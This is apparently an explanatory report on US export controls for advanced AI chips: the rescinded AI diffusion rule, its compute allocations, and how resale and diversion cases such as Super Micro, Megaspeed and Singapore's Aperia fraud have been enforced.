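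BIS asked applicants for national status how they would verify that chips had not left the country. One method it suggested was to measure how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chips can be. Current law places no similar general duty on chip owners.

### Individual licenses and country limits

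A buyer in the middle group that could not use an exception or obtain validated status would have needed an individual license. BIS would have presumed approval until the country reached its total allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, then refused further applications. A government could have raised its country's allocation by up to 100% by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips.

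Sellers had to submit a purchase order with each application, so that companies could not reserve part of an allocation for sales they had not made. Licenses generally lasted one year instead of the usual four. BIS promised to publish running totals of how much of the allocations companies had used.

| Limit or trigger | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| LPP: notice before a shipment | 3.2 million | about 200 |
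| LPP: yearly limit per buyer | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| AIA: buyer's certificate goes to BIS | 253 million | about 16,000 |
| Individual licenses: country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| The same allocation, doubled after government assurances | 1.58 billion | about 99,800 |
| National validated end user: limit in late 2026 | 4.27 billion | about 270,000 |
| National validated end user: limit in 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

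A country could have received far more chips than its allocation covered, because chips sent to national validated end users did not count toward the allocation. But newer chips would have used up an allocation faster. The 790 million TPP allocation would have covered only about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at about 60,000 TPP each.

### The 1,000 H100s under both rules

Suppose the AI diffusion rule had come into force as written and the Malaysian operator sold its 1,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of 15,832,000, in December 2026. The table compares the results with current law. In this example, the servers fall under 4A090.a, nobody involved is on a restricted party list, and the buyer will use the chips for ordinary commercial work.

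| Buyer | Rule | License | Notice to BIS | Records | Limits on the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company | AI diffusion rule | Yes, with a presumption of approval within the country allocation | Application and purchase order | License file, five years | License terms; new license for any resale in Malaysia |
| | Today | Yes | Application | License file, five years | License terms; new license for resale in Malaysia, except to a US-owned buyer |
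| Malaysian subsidiary of a US cloud company | AI diffusion rule | Yes, with a presumption of approval, unless validated status covered the sale | Application, or the buyer's half-yearly reports | License or validated end-user file, five years | License terms or validated end-user duties |
| | Today | No, if the seller reports the sale | Seller's report | Evidence for the report | License for resale in Malaysia, except to a US-owned buyer |
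| Indonesian company | AI diffusion rule | No, under LPP | Notice before shipment, then the certificate within 30 days | LPP file, five years | 699 more H100s under LPP that year; license for any resale in Indonesia |
| | Today | Yes | Application | License file, five years | License terms; license for resale in Indonesia, except to a US-owned buyer |
| Japanese company | AI diffusion rule | No, under AIA | None, unless the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP | AIA file, five years | No resale outside the allied group without authorization |
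| | Today | No | None | Uncertain for a Malaysian seller | No general limit; license needed for some buyers and countries |

As is the case today, the operator would have needed a license to sell the chips to the Shanghai group's Malaysian subsidiary or to a company in China, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial.

The AI diffusion rule would have restricted the sale to Indonesia less than current law does, although critics remember it as the stricter measure. The operator would have needed only a notice and a certificate to send all 1,000 chips there, but it now needs a license.

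The sale to the Malaysian company would have used about 2% of Malaysia's allocation without adding any chips to the country. BIS planned to add up the computing power it licensed to each destination, excluding chips shipped before 2025. If the operator bought its chips in 2024, they would apparently have counted for the first time in this sale.

It is less clear how the American cloud company's subsidiary could have received the chips. Section 748.15 described data center status in one place as permitting exports and reexports, and in another as also permitting in-country transfers. The operator would have needed BIS to confirm that a sale within Malaysia qualified.

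### Whether BIS would have known about every transfer

Even if everyone had obeyed the AI diffusion rule, BIS would not have known about every later transfer. It would have learned about sales under individual licenses from the applications, LPP shipments from the certificates, and validated companies' transfers from their reports, up to several months afterward. But it would have had a large gap in its knowledge of transfers within the allied group under AIA, and a smaller one for transfers between factories under ACM.

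If the Japanese buyer had resold 400 of the H100s to a German company, the seller would have kept a certificate and normally sent nothing to BIS. A company could have built up almost 16,000 H100s in this way before BIS received a certificate. The buyer would have had to certify only once, so later purchases would not have required a new certificate.

BIS would also have had difficulty linking the half-yearly reports to particular chips, because the rule required companies to report quantities and types but not serial numbers. If a validated company reported 10,000 H100s and an inspector found 10,000, some of them could have been replacements for chips that had gone elsewhere.

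The rule would have given BIS far more information about chip sales in most of the world than it gets now. Outside the allied group, sales to companies that would run the chips would generally have needed a license, a certificate or validated status. Today the operator's reports and license applications cover the five added countries and the D groups, but a sale from Brazil to Poland or within Switzerland normally produces no record at BIS.

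### The objections and the replies

Chip makers argued that the rule would damage American companies more than Chinese ones. In January 2025 Nvidia said the rule would control technology already found in ordinary computers and push customers toward foreign suppliers. BIS had partly answered this objection in the rule by leaving most gaming hardware unrestricted and allowing small orders with little paperwork. The more serious worry was that customers who wanted tens of thousands of chips could not be sure of getting them.

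Those customers probably had no other supplier, at least in 2025. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably deliver most or all of them within China. Although his administration had just abandoned the rule, his estimate supports the rule's defenders on this point. It is weak evidence about later years, because a cap on American sales would have given Chinese manufacturers a reason to expand.

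Cloud companies objected to different parts of the rule. Oracle said BIS was regulating ordinary commercial cloud services as if every large data center trained dangerous models. Microsoft objected mainly to the caps, which it said would make customers in the middle group of countries doubt that American companies could supply them. Defenders could reply that universal status gave large American cloud companies a better route into those countries than any local competitor had. But that advantage strengthens a Malaysian or Polish company's complaint that BIS would have put it at a disadvantage in its own market.

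The excluded governments objected to their place in the ranking as well as to the limits. The European Commission said on the day BIS announced the rule that the United States should see the whole European Union as an economic opportunity, not a security risk. Although the EU is a single market, a German company could expand freely in Munich but would have faced different rules for a site in Warsaw. BIS replied that governments could earn a larger allocation through assurances and that companies could apply for validated status. The rule also placed no new restrictions on using advanced models over the internet in any country.

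The caps would probably have been binding for the most ambitious countries. The 35,000 GB300 chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in the United Arab Emirates in November 2025 have a combined TPP of:

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

This single approval was more than two and a half times the country's three-year allocation, and would have exceeded it even if the allocation had been doubled. It was also above the 1.58 billion TPP that a national validated end user could have had in one country at the end of 2025. Because the caps were meant to limit such clusters, the later approval shows how far the two administrations differed over whether to allow them, not that the caps were wrong.

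Some supporters thought the rule was too lenient on small purchases. Anthropic, an American AI developer, backed the framework in April 2025 but asked BIS to lower the quantity that buyers could receive without a license, because smugglers could exploit it. The rule defined a buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not have used several subsidiaries to exceed the limit. But a smuggler could have set up ten companies with no visible connection, each able to receive 1,699 H100s a year. BIS would have had ten certificates to compare, more than it would have for similar purchases in most countries today.

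When BIS abandoned the rule, it called the requirements "burdensome", according to Kharon, a compliance data company. In January BIS had estimated that the rule would add only 800 submissions and that each license application would take about half an hour. That estimate looks low for a worldwide requirement, and it left out the cost of guards, outside assessors and new security systems. But "burdensome" is hard to justify for an allied buyer of a few hundred chips, which would have had to sign only one certificate.

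### From non-enforcement to rescission

The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. It called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

The announcement did not change the regulations. The department published two versions of it, one saying that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. The difference mattered when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, whether the department should have sent its decision to Congress for review.

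GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) found that the department's announced refusal to enforce the AI diffusion rule was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress before they take effect. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed because the policy covered everyone and was not a draft or a step in a longer procedure. GAO also found that the planned rescission of the AI diffusion rule was not final, so there was no rescission for Congress to review yet. In the meantime, GAO noted, the AI diffusion rule remained "legally in effect".

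The decision did not force BIS to enforce the rule, but it confirmed that companies were in an awkward position. According to Pillsbury, they had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. Suppose a dealer in Brazil sold 500 H100s to another Brazilian company in August 2025 without a license. The published rule required a license, but BIS had said it would not enforce that requirement. On a literal reading, General Prohibition Ten could also have applied to later owners who knew about the sale. A court would be unlikely to uphold a penalty after BIS's clear public promise, but a bank or a cautious buyer might still have asked for a legal opinion.

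The decision not to enforce the rule also left the older headquarters test in doubt until BIS issued guidance in May 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the policy had created an opening for Chinese companies abroad. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.

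BIS made at least one earlier attempt to formally rescind parts of the AI diffusion rule. On February 26, 2026, it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). The government's published agenda said that BIS intended to rescind portions of the diffusion rule and issue a more streamlined framework. BIS withdrew the draft about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In a mid-2026 review, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that the diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

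BIS removed most of the AI diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after the announcement. In the removal notice, BIS stated that the rule "has never been enforced".

### What survived

The worldwide license requirement, the country allocations, the control on model weights, and license exceptions AIA and LPP no longer apply. License exception ACM and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips remain. ACM is needed less than expected because exports of these chips to most countries no longer require a license. It is now useful mainly in the D:1 and D:4 countries and the five added countries, where chips pass through factories and warehouses before reaching their users.

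The shorter license period also appears to still be in force. The AI diffusion rule put it in Part 750 of the EAR, which is not among the parts that BIS lists as amended in November. The period applies to items listed in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which now contains the license requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries. If BIS has not changed the provision separately, the operator's license to sell its H100s to a Malaysian company would normally expire after one year, so the operator would need to agree on a delivery date before then.

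The data center version of the validated end-user program dates from October 2024, before the AI diffusion rule, so repealing that rule would not by itself end the program. The universal and national versions, and their allocations, may no longer be available. Operators need to check the current § 748.15 to see what remains.

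## How the rules have been enforced against resale abroad

The main cases over AI chips resold abroad concern events from 2023 to 2025, so they rest on rules that predate the November 2026 rule. US prosecutors have obtained a guilty plea in a case over $2.5 billion of servers, but other defendants deny the charges or have not appeared in court. Authorities in Singapore and Taiwan have brought their own cases, mostly over allegations that someone lied to a supplier or forged documents.

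### Fines and prison terms

BIS can seek a civil fine through its own administrative proceedings. The Export Control Reform Act sets the maximum for each violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The adjusted amount was $374,474 in 2025. For AI chips, the maximum is usually twice the transaction value, because that exceeds the adjusted amount for any deal worth more than about $187,000, such as a sale of ten H100s at $20,000 each.

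If the Malaysian operator sold its 1,000 H100s to the Shanghai group's subsidiary for $20 million without a license, the maximum fine for the sale would be:

2 × $20 million = $40 million

BIS has fined a company over sales abroad of foreign-made goods. In April 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate and its Singapore subsidiary agreed to pay $300 million for supplying more than 7.4 million drives to Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The charges included reexports and in-country transfers, and BIS relied on a foreign direct product rule, the kind of rule that also covers an H100 made in Taiwan. Unlike Seagate, a Malaysian reseller may not have a large American business to protect.

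A willful violation is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors often add charges of conspiring to smuggle goods from the United States and conspiring to defraud the government, each with a maximum of five years. The smuggling charge applies only to goods that leave the United States. If a foundry makes a chip in Taiwan and a dealer ships it from Malaysia to China, prosecutors would have to rely mainly on the export control charge.

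### Measures against companies and people abroad

The US government has other measures for foreign parties that may never pay a fine or stand trial.

| Measure | What the government must show | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary denial order | The order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation | No dealings in items subject to the EAR for up to 180 days, renewable |
| Denial order after a conviction | A conviction under one of several listed laws | The same ban for up to ten years |
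| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe that the party is involved in activities contrary to US interests, or poses a significant risk of it | Others need a license to supply the party, with no end date |
| Seizure and forfeiture | A link between the property and a violation | Loss of chips or money within reach of US or cooperating officials |
| Extradition | Usually, conduct that is a crime in both countries | Trial in the United States |

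A denial order is harsher than an Entity List entry, which mainly restricts what a company can receive. The order bars the company from taking part in transactions and bars others from servicing the controlled goods it already has. A data center on the Entity List can keep running chips it obtained lawfully, but it needs a license to receive replacement boards, so it may lose capacity as its hardware fails.

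### The Super Micro servers

The best documented case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. In a March 2026 press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

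According to the indictment, the three worked with brokers who had customers in China. They arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order the servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and executives of Company-1 allegedly supplied false documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

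Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Justice Department's release. The release gives a value for shipments to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went there. *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, instead treats the full $2.5 billion of purchases as the value of the diversion.

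Taken alone, the shipment from Southeast Asia to China was a reexport. But if the defendants planned from the start to send American-assembled servers on to China, they were also arranging an export from the United States to China. This helps prosecutors, because a defendant whose own part ended in Taiwan cannot easily argue that only Company-1 broke the law.

According to the press release, the defendants allegedly hid the scheme by setting out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some of the replicas were there for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. The press release does not explain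 what first led investigators to the scheme.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left the company's board. Chang had not appeared in court when Sun pleaded guilty. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

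On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth person to the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shuwei "Sam" Shao alongside Liaw and Chang, and alleges that some of the diversion was on behalf of the Singapore company Megaspeed and its customers. Attorney General Todd Blanche alleged that Shao used his companies as a front to hide who had really ordered the servers. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that each of the three faces the same charges as the original defendants and that the case against Shao involves more than 1,000 servers.

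If the allegations are true, the defendants ignored the license requirement for China and made false statements about the end user. The manufacturer audited its customer, but an audit that relies on boxes and stickers can miss replicas with genuine-looking labels. Even with a list of serial numbers, the auditors would have had to switch on a sample of servers and read the identifiers stored in the chips, or run a test that only working chips could complete.

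The November 2026 rule could have changed the delivery to Company-1, but not the legal status of the shipments to China, which already needed a license. If Company-1 was in one of the five added countries and had no US parent, its suppliers would now need a license before delivery. BIS could then ask why the company wanted $2.5 billion of servers and where it would run them. The false documents might have deceived BIS too, but a refusal would have stopped the servers before they reached Southeast Asia.

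### Megaspeed and its Malaysian unit

Megaspeed International, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, was a large buyer of Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that press reports have linked Alice Huang, the company's former chief executive, to $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of those chips may have gone to China. No public finding establishes that any of the chips went there.

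The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity through BIS's own monitoring in 2024 and opened the investigation, according to a government statement that Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) summarizes. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected a site with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

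Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that the company has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance. Megaspeed is not a defendant in the December 8 indictment, though prosecutors allege that the defendants acted partly on its behalf.

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List in late November 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had taken place.

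One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, according to press reports that Bot Mutiny cites. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. If its ultimate parent is Chinese, Apex already needed a license for controlled AI chips under the headquarters test. The listing extends the license requirement to ordinary equipment that a data center also needs, such as network switches and spare parts.

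BIS named several Megaspeed companies separately, which matters while the affiliates rule is suspended.

About 17 months passed between Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed and the listing. Nvidia's decision did not bind a secondhand dealer with its own stock. Until November 19, 2026, such a dealer could generally have sold H100s to Megaspeed in Singapore or Malaysia without a US license, if Megaspeed had no Chinese parent and the dealer had no reason to suspect diversion.

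On November 13, 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, had re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The ministry added that it had never cleared either company. BIS put Speedmatrix on the Entity List twelve days later.

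It is not yet clear which duty was breached, if any, because that depends on where the chips are and who used them. If Speedmatrix sent H100s to China without a license, it reexported them unlawfully. If it kept them in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers, it may not have done anything BIS regulated at the time, subject to the dispute over earlier data center deployments. Its purchases could also have required a license under the headquarters test.

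Whichever account is right, under the November 2026 rule BIS would have reviewed the deals before delivery instead of asking Nvidia for its sales records afterward. Because Megaspeed has no US parent, suppliers would have needed a license for each delivery of H100s to it in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand. Megaspeed would also have needed a license to supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies from those sites.

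### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore has charged five people and six companies over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. Its prosecutors rely on fraud and money laundering law, not on the EAR.

The fraud charges center on the Aperia Group, three companies that bought servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that between November 2023 and February 2025, three Aperia executives allegedly told the suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that another firm, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep the servers and lease them to customers. Preliminary investigations found that servers from Dell and Super Micro went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the case involved transactions worth about US$390 million.

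In November 2026 the case expanded to companies that had bought from Aperia. Police allege that two firms, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates the alleged purchases to between May 2024 and February 2025. Shi Bingzhe, an officer of both firms, faces 41 charges, each with a maximum of ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

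Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, traces the case to a US investigation of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. But Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that the authorities had acted on an anonymous tip-off, which did not come from another country.

None of the defendants has been convicted, and convictions for fraud would not establish that anyone violated the EAR. In 2024 a company in Singapore could generally ship H100s to Malaysia, or sell them to another company in Singapore, without a US license. It needed one if the buyer had a Chinese parent or if it knew the chips would go on to China. The Singapore charges do not depend on either fact, and the authorities have not said publicly where the servers ended up.

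The issue is therefore the buyer's duty to tell its supplier the truth about the end user. The case against Shi also resembles a violation of General Prohibition Ten, which restricts dealings with goods involved in a known violation. Police allege that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers came from Aperia's fraud. On that theory, someone who did not lie to Dell or Super Micro can still be guilty for taking the goods afterward.

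Of the three cases, the November 2026 rule would probably have changed this one the most. If none of the companies had a US parent, Aperia's suppliers would have needed a license to deliver to it in Singapore. Aperia would have needed another to sell the servers to Superphi or ship them to Malaysia. US prosecutors would not have had to prove that the servers went to China, because a willful sale without a license would have been a crime wherever the servers ended up.

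### Defendants outside US courts

US prosecutors have had the most success with people they can arrest in the United States. Officers arrested Liaw and Sun there, but Chang, a citizen of Taiwan, was a fugitive when the March indictment became public. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China, so an indictment may do little more than limit where a fugitive there can safely travel.

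Malaysia has an extradition treaty with the United States, and in 2021 it extradited a North Korean businessman to face money laundering charges there. The treaty requires the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries, so extradition is more likely for someone who lied to a supplier or broke Malaysian export law than for someone who only sold chips within Malaysia without a US license.

Seizure is also much easier while the chips are on American soil, because BIS has no power to enter a warehouse in Johor and take servers away. In Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, US authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia chips and cash. A Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The network's members relabeled the chips under a false company name in American warehouses,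 so agents could intercept some before they left the country.

A fine is hard to collect from a company with no American assets. BIS can follow the fine with a denial order, which would hurt a data center that depends on Nvidia for new hardware. But a shell company set up for one shipment has little to lose, and its owners can register another under a different name.

### Proving what a seller knew

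In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully, which is difficult when several companies handle the same goods. Each can produce an invoice and claim that it believed what the next company told it. In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer's files allegedly contained documents naming Company-1 as the end user, which would have made the deal look lawful.

Prosecutors therefore depend on evidence from inside the scheme. In that case they cite encrypted messages about delivery addresses in China and the camera footage of the replicas. A seller who never writes down the real destination and deals with only one intermediary leaves much less evidence.

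BIS can avoid some of this difficulty with a civil case, since selling without a required license is a violation whatever the seller knew. It still has to show who received the chips, and the documents may be in a country where it cannot enforce a subpoena. Adding a company to the Entity List takes less evidence, which helps explain why BIS listed Megaspeed before any court had tested the allegations. A company can therefore lose access to American goods without having broken the rules. It can ask BIS to remove it from the list, but it has to disprove a risk rather than answer a specific charge.

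### BIS officers abroad

BIS posts export control officers at a few US embassies and consulates, where they check whether goods are with the buyer named in the paperwork. The Center for a New American Security, a US research organization, reported in 2025 that one officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, but these covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

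BIS's budget has grown since then. It rose from $191 million in fiscal year 2025 to $235 million in 2026, though the administration had asked for about $303 million, mainly to expand enforcement. The increase came before the November rule added applications and reports from five more countries, so some of the new capacity will go to processing them.

More officers would help only if they could test working servers as well as count boxes. One officer can count the boxes in a warehouse in a day, but the replicas in the Super Micro case were meant to pass that kind of check. Testing a sample of working servers takes longer and requires technical staff. The officer also needs the host government's cooperation, which BIS had when it inspected Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025.

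### Malaysian permits and other local laws

Malaysia can stop a shipment at its own border. On July 14, 2025, its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a strategic trade permit. The requirement also covers transshipment and transit through Malaysia. The ministry also cited a catch-all provision in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires at least 30 days' notice before someone ships an unlisted item that they know or reasonably suspect will be misused.

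The permit can work only if Malaysian customs reads "US origin" broadly. A foundry in Taiwan makes the H100, so a test based only on country of manufacture would miss most Nvidia accelerators. The ministry presumably meant to include them, since they were the reason for the measure, but an exporter should ask the ministry before relying on a narrower reading.

The permit gives Malaysia information about lawful shipments that BIS does not routinely receive. Customs officers investigating Speedmatrix can compare its imports with its permits and the servers still in its halls. If 500 servers are missing and no permit covers them, the company must show that it sold them within Malaysia or that they left before the requirement began. The comparison cannot show where missing servers went, and an exporter who labels servers as ordinary computer parts may not appear in the permit records.

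Singapore has so far used its fraud law against resale. The government does not consider itself obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it can use the fraud law because lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore regardless of why the supplier wanted the information. The police can also act against property that US agencies could not easily reach. In the Aperia case, they seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

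Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents that concealed server exports to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes the news site Ars Technica. The nine reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. Defendants who are in Taiwan can be tried there even though it has no extradition treaty with the United States.

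These laws help least with an open sale inside one country. Suppose the Malaysian operator sells its H100s to the Shanghai group's Malaysian subsidiary, with accurate invoices and no plan to move them. Neither a fraud charge nor the Malaysian permit requirement would apply, because the operator lies to nobody and no chip crosses the border. The sale would still violate the EAR without a license, but the United States would probably have to enforce the rule alone.
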